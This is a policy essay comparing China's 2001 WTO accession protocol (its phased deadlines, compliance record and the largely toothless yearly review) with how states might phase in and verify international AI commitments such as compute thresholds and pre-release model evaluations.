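# What trade accession protocols teach about phasing and verifying AI commitments

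## What is a trade accession protocol, and why compare one with an AI agreement?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an intergovernmental body whose members agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them. It opened on 1 January 1995 and took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that 23 countries concluded in 1947. A country that wants to join must negotiate its terms of entry with the existing members. The treaty text that sets those terms, called an accession protocol, lists what the country must change, by when, and how other members may check on it and protect themselves in the meantime. China's 2001 protocol is the most elaborate.

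Most-favoured-nation treatment, a principle of trade law in Article I of GATT, forbids a member to give one trading partner better terms than another. Despite its name, the rule puts all members on an equal footing. The WTO (1996) presents it as a protection for countries with little economic leverage, since they receive the best terms that anyone else has won. For example, *China and the World Trade Organization* (Morrison 2002), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that China promised the United States in 1999 to cut its tariff on cars from 80–100% to 25% by 2006. Once China was a member, carmakers in every other member country got the same rate.

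National treatment, in Article III of GATT, governs how a country treats imports after they clear customs. Canada's Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade explained it as a ban on discrimination against foreign goods, services and holders of intellectual property inside the importing country's market. China may charge the agreed tariff on a foreign car at the border, but it may not tax that car more heavily than a Chinese one.

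### How a country joins

A government applies to join the WTO by making a formal written request. The General Council, where all members sit, then appoints a working party open to any interested member, and the applicant submits a memorandum on its trade laws and answers written questions about it (Grammling, 2009, *The WTO Accession Process*).

Talks then run on two tracks. In the working party, the members and the applicant agree on which laws must change and when. Meanwhile, each interested member negotiates one-to-one with the applicant over market access, meaning tariff rates, quotas and the service businesses that foreigners may run. The negotiators merge the most generous promises from these bilateral deals into schedules, which are tables of commitments on goods and services. *World Trade Organization* (2002), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that most-favoured-nation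 treatment then extends those promises to all members, including any that never asked for them.

The finished package consists of the protocol, the working party's report and the schedules. Members approve it first in the working party and then in the General Council or the Ministerial Conference, the WTO's highest authority. The second approval formally needs only a two-thirds majority, but Morrison notes that members have in practice relied on consensus, under which a decision passes only if no member present objects. *WTO Accessions*, from the US Trade Representative's office, gives the same account. *WTO accession of new Members*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), goes slightly further and says entry takes "unanimous agreement". Any one member can therefore hold up an applicant. After approval, the applicant ratifies the package under its own law and becomes a member 30 days after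 it notifies the WTO of its ratification.

### Why the bargaining runs one way

Article XII of the agreement that founded the WTO allows a state to join "on terms to be agreed" between it and the organisation. Qin (2003), in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*, pointed out that the article puts no limit on those terms, so existing members can ask an applicant to do things they do not do themselves. The applicant can ask for more time or for exceptions, but it has little to demand in return, because the members' own tariffs are already fixed and it will receive those rates through most-favoured-nation treatment once it joins.

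*Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (Pelc 2011) compares eighteen entrants product by product, controlling for how heavily each had protected the product before it joined. It finds that entrants with more to offer had to concede more, whereas in an ordinary trade round a large market gives a country bargaining power. Pelc argues that accession suspends reciprocity, so the export interests of existing members drive the terms. Middle-income countries ended up with the strictest terms, because members demanded less of the poorest applicants and the richest had the expertise to bargain well.

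Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, studied accession working parties since 1968 and argued that members join those where the applicant's entry would strongly affect their own trade, so that they can delay the applicant or extract concessions. This pattern doesn't prove the motive, since a government with a lot of trade at stake might join just to follow the talks. Even so, an applicant tends to negotiate with the countries that have the most reason to press it.

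Members have disagreed about whether it is fair to ask more of newcomers than of existing members. According to Qin, some called it an abuse of economic power in debates in the late 1990s. Others answered that existing members were still adding to their own commitments, so some reciprocity was in order. Grammling favored abolishing the bilateral talks.

### China's route, 1986 to 2001

China was one of GATT's original parties, but its status lapsed in 1950, soon after the founding of the People's Republic. On 10 July 1986 it asked to resume that status. GATT's council set up a working party on 4 March 1987 under a Swiss chairman, Pierre-Louis Girard, which met 20 times by 1995 without agreeing on terms. China then applied to the new WTO on 7 December 1995. The GATT working party became the WTO working party, kept its chairman and met 18 more times, the last on 17 September 2001.

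The WTO working party on China's accession did not meet between 24 July 1998 and 21 March 2000, according to the meeting dates in its report. During that gap, on 15 November 1999, the United States and China concluded their bilateral agreement. Qin found that the "Protocol language" in that agreement was copied almost word for word into the final protocol, which would govern China's trade with every WTO member.

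Much of the argument was over whether China should get the gentler treatment that WTO rules allow developing countries. China's representative claimed it should, putting the country's 1999 output at about $990 billion and the net income of its rural residents in 1998 at about $260 a head. Other members pointed to the economy's size and rapid growth. Morrison describes the result as a compromise in which China immediately and extensively cut its trade barriers but kept some protection, or a transition period, for sensitive sectors.

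The final steps went quickly. On 13 September 2001, China finished the last of the bilateral agreements that 37 members had requested, and the working party concluded its talks four days later. Ministers meeting in Doha approved China's entry on 10 November, and China notified its ratification the next day. It became the WTO's 143rd member on 11 December, after what GAO called the longest accession process up to then.

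### What the protocol contains

Every member that joined the WTO before China signed an accession protocol with a main text of two pages at most, nearly all of it standard wording. The main text of China's protocol is 11 pages long and has 17 substantive sections. The protocol also has nine annexes and, by Qin's count, incorporates 143 paragraphs of the working party's report by reference. GAO put the full agreement at more than 800 pages and counted 685 commitments on how China would run its trade regime, in addition to its market-access commitments for goods and services.

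Many of these are WTO-plus obligations, which go beyond what the WTO agreements require of other members. For instance, China had to set up an enquiry point to answer questions about its trade measures from "any individual, enterprise or WTO Member", generally within 30 days, a broader duty to private persons than any other member had.

The following parts matter most here. They come from the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), except the annex titles, which come from the contents list that the Chinese government published.

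| Part of the protocol | What it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | The right of all enterprises in China to import and export | Within three years of accession |
| Section 15 | The nonmarket-economy method: other members may set aside Chinese prices and costs when they calculate dumping (selling abroad below normal value) | The main clause expires after 15 years |
| Section 16 | The special safeguard: other members may limit surging imports from China alone | Ends after 12 years |
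| Section 18 | The transitional review of China's compliance | Yearly for eight years, final round by year ten |
| Annexes 1A and 1B | Information China supplies for the review, and the issues for the General Council | As Section 18 |
| Annexes 2A, 2B and 3 | Goods left to state traders; goods and non-tariff barriers that China opens up in steps | Dates in 2B and 3 |
| Annexes 4, 5A, 5B and 6 | Price controls, subsidies and export duties | Varies |
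| Annex 7 | Other members' restrictions on Chinese goods | Agreed timetables |
| Annexes 8 and 9 | Schedules for goods and services | Item by item |

Sections 5 and 18 gave China extra duties. Sections 15 and 16 denied China protections that other members have, and Qin calls such rules "WTO-minus". Only Annex 7 in the table required existing members to act, and only to phase out or otherwise deal with restrictions that were already inconsistent with WTO rules.

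### What an AI commitment between states might cover

An AI agreement could take many forms, but two kinds of commitment are concrete enough to compare with a protocol. One concerns compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. States could agree on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for example, a government might have to report every training run in its territory above that figure, or forbid such runs, which would make the threshold a cap.

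The other kind concerns model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A state might promise that its developers will submit new models for testing before release, for example to find out whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. Here the test result is evidence that the state is keeping its word.

Both kinds of agreement raise the problem of verification, or how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the rules. Proposals for AI agreements have mainly looked to arms control. An early example, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), studied five security arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, and the Biological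 Weapons Convention. Its main lesson was that verification is essential. The nuclear and chemical bodies can send inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work.

Trade offers many more cases than arms control of a state accepting special duties as a condition of entry. By Grammling's count, 25 countries joined the WTO between 1995 and May 2009, each on terms set out in its own protocol. Arms control is still a sensible place to start, because it also deals with dangerous capabilities and rivals who distrust each other, and it includes a bargain a little like an accession. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions, and the United States withdrew three years later.

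### Where the comparison holds, and where it is weakest

Nobody drafted these protocols with AI in mind, so carrying their lessons across is a matter of inference. Four features of the two situations make it worth trying:

- The parties are unequal. China faced members who could keep it out. In AI, a few states have most of the advanced chips and the strongest models, and the rest would bargain from behind.
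- The duties can't all start at once. China had to rewrite laws and give farmers and state firms time to adjust. A government can't report training compute until it has some way of counting it, and it can't submit models for testing until the parties agree on the tests.
- Each side doubts that the other will comply. Some members of China's working party questioned discrepancies in the trade statistics China had supplied, and the two sides took the matter to a separate group of experts. Training runs take place inside data centres and pass no customs post, so the doubts would probably be greater.
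- The transition itself can do harm. Importing countries feared a surge of Chinese goods, while analysts warned of job losses among Chinese farmers and workers in inefficient state firms. A state that limits its AI development first may fear that a rival will pull ahead before the rival's own duties begin.

The main difference is what the parties gain. Opening up to trade benefits both sides, even when the bargaining is lopsided, because lower tariffs help foreign exporters and give domestic buyers cheaper goods. The working party's report referred to "mutual benefits". According to Morrison, China's reasons for wanting membership included access to WTO dispute settlement, which would reduce the threat of unilateral restrictions on its exports, and an argument that Chinese reformers could use at home.

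When two states agree to cap their AI training runs, each gives up capability in return for the other's restraint and a lower shared risk. If one cheats, the other has given up capability for nothing and may have fallen behind. An AI agreement would therefore need more assurance at the outset than a trade agreement does, and a mechanism that worked tolerably in trade under loose checking could fail here. This applies most strongly to caps. Duties to report or test are less of a burden, mainly some loss of secrecy and some delay, so they are probably closer to the trade case.

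The WTO could also withhold membership and the trading terms that come with it, both of which were valuable to applicants. An AI agreement would have to create its own incentive for countries to join. Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing the benefits of safe AI applications, much as the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry.

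## How were China's obligations staged, and were the deadlines met?

Most of the 685 commitments that GAO counted in China's terms of entry took effect on the day it joined. The others were staged obligations, due to take effect in steps on dates fixed in advance. They mainly covered tariffs, import quotas, the right to import and export, and foreign entry into services such as banking and insurance.

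The total of 685 commitments is a poor measure of how much China had to change. GAO classed 281 of them as guidance on procedure, such as how many days an office may take to issue an import licence, and 123 as promises to follow WTO rules that already applied to every member. Only 57 required China to write, amend or repeal a law or regulation, though a commitment could fall into more than one class.

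### The timetable

The dates below come from GAO and from *China's Compliance with World Trade Organization Obligations* (2004), in which the trade lawyer Stewart reviewed the first two years of membership for a commission that advises the US Congress.

| Deadline | What China had to do by then |
|---|---|
| December 2001 (entry) | Accept a ceiling on every tariff; end export subsidies; let non-bank companies finance car purchases |
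| April 2002 (4 months) | Accept the WTO's code of good practice on product standards |
| December 2002 (12 months) | Ensure that every conformity-assessment body, which tests and certifies products, can handle both imported and domestic goods; give full trading rights to joint ventures with a minority foreign share |
| June 2003 (18 months) | Divide work among those bodies by task and type of product, whatever the product's origin |
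| December 2003 (2 years) | Give full trading rights to joint ventures with a majority foreign share; let foreign banks serve Chinese companies in yuan in listed cities |
| December 2004 (3 years) | Give trading rights to all enterprises; lift geographic limits on foreign insurers |
| January 2005 | End the quotas and import licences listed in Annex 3 |
| December 2006 (5 years) | Let foreign banks serve all Chinese clients in yuan, anywhere in the country |
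| December 2007 (6 years) | Lift geographic limits on foreign providers of basic telecoms |
| January 2010 | Complete the last tariff cuts |

Many of these duties also had smaller steps. Yuan banking opened in four cities on entry and in 16 more over the next four years. The share of primary risks that foreign insurers had to pass to a Chinese reinsurer in some lines of business started at 20%, then fell to 15%, 10%, 5% and, after four years, zero. The protocol's nearest parallel to a duty on model evaluations is its pair of deadlines for conformity-assessment bodies. Every body had to be able to test both foreign and domestic goods by the first deadline, and China had to reassign the work among them by the second.

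The tariff cuts had the longest schedule, running until 2010, but most were finished by 2005. China bound more than 7,000 tariff lines, which means it promised not to raise those tariffs above a stated ceiling, and about half of the ceilings kept falling after entry. The average ceiling was due to drop from about 14% in 2001 to under 10% in 2010. Only a few products, such as fresh strawberries, had cuts scheduled until 2010. Officials at the US Trade Representative's office told GAO that its work had focused too much on end dates, since most of the benefits would arrive early.

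GAO worried that the steps depended on one another. China had agreed to reserve part of its tariff-rate quotas for private traders. A tariff-rate quota sets a low tariff on a fixed amount of a product and a high tariff on anything beyond it. But few private companies could use their share directly until they had the right to import, which many would not get before 2004. Foreign companies also had to wait until 2004 for most of the rights they needed to distribute goods inside China. A concession could therefore take effect on time but have little practical value for two or three years.

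### The standstill

Annex 3 covered quotas, import licences and tendering (a requirement to get official approval before a major purchase), which together affected more than 400 products. Under Section 7 of the protocol, China could not increase the protection these measures gave while it was phasing them out. GAO also lists a promise not to introduce non-tariff measures beyond those in the schedule.

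A government that must abolish a quota in three years has an incentive to tighten it in the meantime, either to protect an industry for as long as possible or to have something extra to bargain away. A standstill rule prevents this. The terms for cars went further, requiring the quota to grow by 15% a year until it was abolished. China made similar promises outside Annex 3. It agreed not to extend price controls to goods that the agreement did not name, and not to raise export duties on 84 listed products except in exceptional circumstances.

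A standstill of this kind has two gaps, and both appeared early. It fixes the size of a quota, but a ministry that allocates the quota late will still reduce imports. It also covers only the listed measures. According to Stewart, the US Trade Representative complained in 2003 of new barriers, including a rule requiring wireless equipment to use two encryption standards that differed from the international one. That rule was neither a quota nor a licence, so other countries would have had to challenge it under other WTO rules.

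### Tariffs and quotas

Early forecasts were optimistic about trade in goods. In *Problems on the Road to Liberalisation*, written three months after China joined, Lardy (2002) expected China to meet its tariff promises fairly easily, because its average tariff had already fallen by three-quarters in two decades. He noted that China could also end its remaining quotas and licences by 2005 even if it removed them more slowly than it had recently.

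He was right about tariffs. Stewart compared the rates China published for 2003 and 2004 with the ceilings in its schedule, and found that China had mostly made the cuts on time. The clearest exception was 15 categories of information technology goods. China gave the lower rate only to importers with a certificate from the information ministry guaranteeing that they would use the goods to make finished products in China, a condition the schedule did not allow. The United States blocked China's entry to the WTO committee on information technology trade until China moved responsibility for the certificates to the customs service in January 2003. China joined the committee that April.

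Some tariffs that China set by weight or area rather than value may also have exceeded the ceilings. Stewart estimated that the duty on one kind of photographic film was about 36% of its average import price in 2003, against a ceiling of 10%. He acknowledged that this was a rough test, since confirming a breach would require data on the duties that customs officers actually collected.

China did much worse on quotas, at least in the first two years. It had to allocate the first car quota by the end of December 2001, but applications did not open until February 2002, and the trade ministry began allocating in late April. The ministry also seemed to count car parts against the quota for whole cars, which made the quota look fuller than it was. Allocations were late again in 2003, and the US Trade Representative concluded that the problems were not just those of a new system. In November 2003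 China allowed certain US carmakers, reportedly General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler, to import cars from 2004 without going through Chinese quota holders. The quota system ended on schedule in January 2005.

China fell short on farm goods despite making detailed promises. GAO found 58 commitments on agricultural tariff-rate quotas, 40 of them on procedure, with set dates each year for publishing the quotas, taking applications and reallocating what was left. In 2002, the planning commission that ran the system began allocating quotas about four months late. It set aside part of the quotas for companies that process imports and re-export them, handed out some quotas in amounts too small to be commercially useful, and would not say who had received what. Imports that year filled 7% of the wheat quota, 0.1% of the corn quota and 22% of the cotton quota.

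Low demand may explain part of those figures, but quota administration did improve after pressure. China reallocated the 2002 quotas on time, and in October 2003, after high-level talks with the United States, it issued new rules that ended the separate share for processors and removed some licensing requirements.

### Trading rights

Before the reforms, only companies with official approval could import or export. China was to extend that right in steps over the three years that Section 5 allowed. The capital requirement for wholly Chinese companies would fall from 5 million yuan in the first year to 3 million in the second and 1 million in the third. Joint ventures with a minority foreign share were to have full trading rights by December 2002, and those with a majority foreign share by December 2003.

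China kept its promise to its own companies ahead of schedule. In August 2003, when the schedule still allowed a minimum of 3 million yuan, the actual minimum was 500,000 yuan for manufacturers and 1 million for most trading companies.

China missed both dates for joint ventures. Its January 2003 rules set conditions for forming a foreign-invested trading company. These included average trade with China of at least $30 million a year over the previous three years, registered capital of 50 million yuan, and staff with experience in international trade. China had promised to drop prior-experience and export-performance tests on the day it joined. The same rules applied to majority-foreign ventures after their deadline of 11 December 2003, so those ventures did not get the full rights China had promised by that date.

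China met the final deadline five months early, although the intermediate steps had given foreign companies less than the timetable implied. It revised its Foreign Trade Law in April 2004, and from 1 July companies and individuals could register to trade instead of seeking approval. One possible reason the last step went better is that it needed a general rule, with no categories of company left to argue over. China's leaders may also have preferred to write one new law rather than amend the old system every December. The record doesn't show which explanation is right.

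### Services

Lardy's concern about the agreement was services. Access to services markets depends on rules that domestic regulators write, and he argued that the trade ministry had made promises in Geneva without consulting those regulators enough.

Stewart's findings fit this fairly well. China opened cities to foreign banks and insurers on schedule or early. It approved US life insurers in Beijing, Suzhou and Tianjin two years before it had to. But the regulators then set licence conditions that few companies could meet. The central bank required foreign banks to hold working capital far above international norms, so only large banks could qualify. The insurance regulator told some foreign insurers with branches in China to set up a subsidiary before opening another branch, and it apparently waived this rule for at least one company without explanation.

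China was even later in opening car finance. It had to admit non-bank lenders when it joined the WTO, but the banking regulator issued its final regulations only in October 2003 and the rules on how to apply a month later. The regulations required lenders to have at least 300 million yuan in registered capital, about $36 million at the time.

### Electronic payments: a date without an agreed meaning

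The most serious dispute over a deadline for opening a service sector concerned bank cards. When someone pays by card, a network such as Visa or Mastercard passes the transaction between the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank. In its schedule, China promised to open payment and money transmission services, including credit, charge and debit cards. It also promised to end its limits on foreign institutions' yuan business by December 2006.

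New rules for foreign banks did take effect that month. According to the trade publication Electronic Payments International, the rules let foreign banks that had incorporated in China issue their own cards, but regulators had still not published the rules on payment systems after the first four banks won approval to incorporate. China UnionPay, the Chinese network, kept its position.

The United States opened a WTO dispute (DS413) on 15 September 2010, nearly four years after the deadline. The panel reported on 16 July 2012. It found, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2012), that China required banks issuing cards in the country to join UnionPay's network, meet uniform technical standards and put the UnionPay logo on the cards.

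The ruling was mixed. The panel agreed with the United States that card networks counted as payment services, a point on which the rest of the case depended, and it upheld several claims of discrimination. The WTO Center's *WTO Panel Rules Against China in Dispute Over Electronic Payment Services* explains that the panel read China's market access promise as covering foreign networks established in China, but not those serving it from abroad. The panel also rejected the US claim that UnionPay had a monopoly over all yuan card transactions, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Neither side appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the report on 31 August 2012, according to Delimatsis's *The WTO Outlaws the Privileges of the Chinese Payment Services Giant* (2012).

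Davis Wright Tremaine doubted at the time that the ruling would have as large an effect as the US government believed, and this was a good prediction. China first licensed a foreign card network, American Express, in June 2020, almost eight years after the ruling and more than 13 years after the date in the schedule.

### Government procurement: a promise with no end date

The WTO has a separate Government Procurement Agreement, which opens government purchasing to foreign suppliers and binds only the members that sign it. GAO records that China promised to become an observer to the agreement on joining the WTO, to buy transparently and to give all foreign suppliers an equal opportunity to take part. China also promised to begin negotiating membership of the agreement by making an offer as soon as possible, but did not promise to join.

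China applied to join the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement in December 2007, six years after it joined the WTO. It has revised its offer several times since, and in 2024 it was still negotiating. It's hard to call this a breach, because China never had a deadline. Members could only complain that each offer opened too little of its procurement market.

### Why some duties held and others slipped

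A common explanation is that China met the obligations that were dated, itemised and visible at the border, and fell behind where the outcome depended on licensing discretion or local officials. Its record on tariffs and procurement supports this. The procurement promise was vague and has still not produced a result.

But a date wasn't enough. China missed its dates for car finance, car quotas and trading rights for joint ventures. The farm quotas show that detail wasn't enough either, even for a border measure. For all the late obligations, an official had to act on an individual application before a foreign company got anything. Tariff rates, by contrast, are published, so any importer can compare them with the schedule, and customs applies them to everyone. I'd therefore put most weight on discretion and on who can observe the result, and much less on dates or detail.

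Nearly all the delays above came from central bodies in Beijing, so local officials matter less in this record than the explanation suggests. For the farm quotas, China had promised that a single central authority would make the decisions and local offices would only process paperwork, and it was the central authority that ran late.

Enforcement on the ground mattered most for patents, trademarks and copyright. All of China's commitments in that area fell due when it joined the WTO. Stewart found that the laws improved, but enforcement lagged seriously and piracy remained rampant. He treated this separately from ordinary delay, as a problem that needed new institutions and a long-term change in behaviour, which the immediate deadline did not produce.

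Tariffs had been falling for years before China joined, so the government may have kept the cuts on schedule because it wanted them anyway, not because anyone could check them. Much of the evidence also comes from the US Trade Representative and US companies, who had more reason to report failures than successes. Stewart graded China "no better than 'C'" overall, but he was writing in March 2004, before the new trade law and the end of the quotas.

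### What statistical studies of accession can show

One country's record isn't enough to tell whether governments change their policies because of accession commitments or had already planned the changes, so several economists and political scientists have compared many entrants.

*The Value of Making Commitments Externally* (Tang and Wei, 2009) tracks growth in the years around 42 accessions between 1981 and 2003. Growth rose only in countries that had to make commitments to join. The rise typically lasted about five years and left their economies about 20% larger. Former colonies that had entered GATT through a simple notification, without promising reforms, saw no such gain. The comparison is useful because both groups got the benefits of membership. *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* (Allee and Scalera, 2012) reports a similar pattern in trade, with large gains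 for countries that went through a rigorous accession and little for those that entered more or less automatically.

The most detailed study, *Committing to Grow*, is an IMF working paper by Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) that covers 150 developing and transition economies from 1951 to 2019. It tracks reform before entry with an index from 0 to 1, the share of members' questions in the working-party documents that an applicant had answered by each year. It then regresses annual growth in output per head on the index and on membership, controlling for income, investment, trade and fixed differences between countries and years.

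The coefficient on the index was 0.027, which implies that growth was about 1.5 percentage points a year higher during the negotiations at the index's average value of 0.56. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. It barely changes without China in the sample, and it is 2.1 points for countries that negotiated for longer and 0.5 for those that finished quickly. Growth after entry was higher still, by about 3.6 points, while membership gained under the old GATT rules made no measurable difference.

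The obvious objection is that reform-minded governments choose to apply, and would have grown faster without the WTO. The authors offer several replies:

- Applicants decide when to apply, but existing members decide when they get in.
- Only 12 of 34 entrants had the same chief executive at application and at accession, so a single reforming leader can't explain most cases.
- The result survives when they predict each applicant's progress from that of a neighbour, or of a country that joined at about the same time.
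- The effect disappears when they assign the index to countries at random.

These checks help, but they probably don't remove the problem. Of the 32 entrants in the main sample, 17 were countries where communist rule had ended around 1990. Their economies collapsed and then recovered, and many were negotiating with the WTO during the recovery. Average growth among the entrants was −2.0% a year in the five years before they applied and 3.1% in the five years after. Neighbours went through the same collapse, so using a neighbour's progress as a predictor doesn't solve the problem.

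The index also measures only how far the questioning had got, and it reaches 1 for every country that joins, so it can't show whether a country met its deadlines after entry. Brotto and colleagues do show that the number of questions correlates with the number of laws an applicant enacted (0.77), and they trace some reforms directly to the questioning. For example, working-party members repeatedly asked Comoros about its state monopoly on rice imports. The government resisted at first, then ended the monopoly by decree in June 2023 and joined the WTO the following year. It promised to introduce a value-added tax after entry.

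## Why did the yearly review of China produce so little?

China's accession protocol included a procedure, which no other WTO member had to go through, for checking whether China kept its promises after joining. Growth figures don't measure this. Under Section 18, members held a transitional review of China's compliance every year from 2002 to 2009 and a final one in 2011.

The United States pushed hardest for the yearly review of China. In October 2000, Congress made it a negotiating objective (U.S. Code 2000). GAO traced the demand to doubts about whether China could carry out its commitments, and to members' decision to admit China before all its trade laws complied with WTO rules. The first two reviews ended without conclusions or recommendations. In later rounds, members mostly repeated the same questions.

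### How Section 18 worked

Each round had four steps:

1. China sent information to every WTO body whose work touched its commitments. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* lists sixteen: thirteen committees, on subjects such as agriculture and subsidies, and the three councils for goods, services and intellectual property.
2. Each body reviewed China's compliance in its own field. China could also raise the restrictions that other members had promised to phase out.
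3. The bodies reported upwards. Eleven of the committees reported to the Goods Council, which reported to the General Council.
4. The General Council held its own review. It could make recommendations to China, and also to other members.

Annex 1A listed the information China had to supply. GAO counted about 75 commitments related to the review, and 62 of them concerned information, from trade statistics to how China made and enforced its laws. For the Goods Council, China had to report on repealed laws, export restrictions, its progress in ending state trading in silk, and its rules for government purchasing. The list was uneven. It had no items for the Anti-Dumping Committee, according to the WTO's *Chair's Report to the Council for Trade in Goods* (2009).

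Section 18 also made the review "without prejudice" to any member's rights and obligations. A member could complain about a Chinese law in a committee and bring a legal case over it the next month, or bring the case without raising it in a review.

The drafters left most of the working details open. China had to provide information "in advance of" each committee's review, but they did not specify how many days in advance. Only the General Council's review had a deadline, which the WTO's *Annex 1B* set at 30 days. Section 18 had no rule on whether China must answer in writing or what the reports should contain. The drafters were more careful elsewhere in the protocol, for example in giving China's enquiry point at most 45 days to reply.

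### The first two rounds

Members began to argue about procedure within months of China's entry. Chinese officials refused to let procedure onto the agenda of the early committee meetings, GAO reported, and US agencies did not agree on their own position paper until April 2002. In one committee, the United States proposed that China send its notification 90 days before the review meeting, that members send questions 60 days before, and that China answer 30 days before. It also wanted reports that set members' concerns beside China's responses.

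China rejected this. According to *Monitor With No Teeth* (2006), a law journal article on the first two rounds, China argued that Section 18 already set out its obligations and that a fixed timetable would add to the terms on which it had joined. By mid-2002, members had agreed only that each body would hold its review at its last meeting of the year, as China wanted. The intellectual property council went first, on 17–19 September, according to the WTO's *Transitional Review under Section 18 of the Protocol on the Accession* (2002). The General Council finished the round in December.

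The dispute over written answers was about the wording of Annex 1A, which required China to respond to specific questions from "the General Council or a subsidiary body", a phrase that did not mention individual members. The United States, the European Communities (the EU's name in the WTO at the time) and Japan argued that the review could work only with timely written replies. China answered orally at the meetings. According to the WTO's *Report of the Council for Trade in Goods on China's Transitional Review* (2002), China's representative told the Goods Council in November 2002 that China would "flatly" reject any request that went beyond the protocol, such as Japan's request for written replies. Some members agreed with China's reading, and some thought that others were pushing too hard in the review's first year.

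China submitted its papers late, which left members little time to prepare. *Monitor With No Teeth* puts the average in 2002 at three days before the meeting. GAO gives 16 days for 2002, perhaps because it counted different documents, and 6 days for 2003. At one council, a US representative complained that the short notice made it difficult to respond. The United States also gave less notice in 2003, sending its questions an average of 9 days ahead, down from 34 in 2002. In a few committees, China's representative said he had not had time to prepare answers.

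Vague drafting explains only part of this, because China also missed the one deadline the text set, which was to submit its papers 30 days before the General Council's review. It missed the deadline for the first review, apparently without causing much controversy, and again in 2008 and 2009. China's paper in the WTO's *Transitional Review under Article 18.2 of the Protocol of Accession* (2008) is dated 9 December, for a meeting that began on 18 December. Its 2009 paper came seven days ahead.

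The second round was calmer, mainly because members had given up on changing the procedure. China's representative made one new argument in the Import Licensing Committee, asking whether China had to answer questions, since Section 18 did not expressly require it. The US representative replied that a right to ask questions clearly implied a right to answers. China does not seem to have raised the point again that year.

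### The veto

Section 18 gave the General Council the power to recommend changes but set no rule for how the council or the committees would reach decisions. Annex 1B applied the General Council's ordinary rules of procedure "unless specified otherwise". In practice this meant decisions by consensus, so China, which took part in them, could block any sentence that described it as out of compliance. The drafters could have specified otherwise, for instance by not counting the objection of the member under review.

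The committees adapted by writing reports that nobody could object to. Each report listed the documents that members had submitted and referred to the minutes of the meeting, usually with the relevant pages attached. Japan protested in one committee that a bare record would leave out differences over what the review was for. The chairman replied that members would never reach consensus on a text that interpreted what each of them had said. According to a press account quoted in *Monitor With No Teeth*, the General Council's first report contained only "light and generally unspecific criticism".

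Changing the review procedure also required consensus, so members needed China's consent. US and EU officials said after the 2002 round that they would seek improvements, but by 2003 they had concluded that China would block any attempt, and no member made a formal proposal.

### The risk of litigation

China would have had a good reason to block a critical report even if it privately agreed with it, because other members could have used its consent against it and China would have received nothing in return. Suppose the General Council had concluded that a Chinese tax broke the national treatment rule, and China had joined the consensus. Any member whose exporters paid the tax could then have cited that agreement in a WTO dispute, or used it as leverage in the talks that come before one. *Monitor With No Teeth* describes such consent as a prima facie admission, meaning one that proves the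 point unless China could rebut it.

The no-prejudice clause gave China little protection. It preserved every member's right to bring a case, but it did not stop members from using what they learned in a review as evidence. US officials told GAO that the review let them obtain an official, public position from China on key issues and could help lay the groundwork for disputes. China therefore had reason to be careful about what it put in writing.

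An exchange from 2009 supports this explanation. By then, members were in formal disputes with China over its limits on raw material exports, and the United States and Japan asked about the same limits in the Goods Council's review. China's representative gave some answers but said they were without prejudice to China's position in the disputes, according to the WTO's 2009 report on the review.

The veto and the risk of litigation are separate problems. Members could have adopted critical findings if they had excluded China from the consensus, but China would still have had reason to say as little as possible. Barring the use of reviews in litigation might have led China to speak more freely, but it would have left China's veto over the report in place. A review body for an AI agreement would have to deal with both problems.

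### The tax on semiconductors

The clearest comparison between the review and a legal complaint comes from China's tax on computer chips. China charged 17% value-added tax on both imported and domestic chips sold in the country, then refunded Chinese producers whatever they had paid above 6%, or above 3% in some cases. On a chip priced at 100 yuan before tax, the tax was 17 yuan for an import and, after the refund, 6 or 3 yuan for a Chinese chip (leaving aside any credit for tax on materials). China also gave partial refunds on chips that Chinese firms designed at home and had made abroad.

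This looked like a plain breach of national treatment. Members of the working party had already questioned China's value-added tax before China joined, and China had promised to apply the tax in line with WTO rules. Members brought up the tax on chips in the 2002 review and again in 2003.

Annex 1A also required China to provide information on value-added tax and rebates. In the 2003 paper that the WTO circulated, China gave one row of national totals for 2002: about 814 billion yuan in revenue, of which 187 billion came from imports, and 125 billion in export rebates. These totals didn't show how China taxed particular products, such as chips.

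The United States filed a formal complaint on 18 March 2004, the first by any member against China. By 1 April the European Communities, Japan, Mexico and Taiwan had asked to join the talks. On 8 July, less than four months after the complaint, the US Trade Representative announced a settlement. China agreed to admit no new products or companies to the refund scheme, to end the refunds on chips made abroad, and to stop paying existing beneficiaries by 1 April 2005.

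*Monitor With No Teeth* argues that a stronger review might have made the case unnecessary, because an official finding in 2002 or 2003 would have given the injured members more leverage. It also concedes that China might have held out anyway, since the government saw the tax breaks as central to building a chip industry. The second view seems more likely, because two rounds of questions had already shown China that several large trading partners objected, and it would have learned little from a finding. The complaint, however, raised the prospect of a ruling that China could not veto.

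The chip case was also unusually easy to bring, because a published Chinese policy document set out the refunds. China sometimes changed its taxes without facing a formal complaint. In June 2003 it ended preferential value-added tax treatment for about 20 products, though several others kept it. The public record doesn't show whether questions in the review influenced that decision.

### Who kept asking

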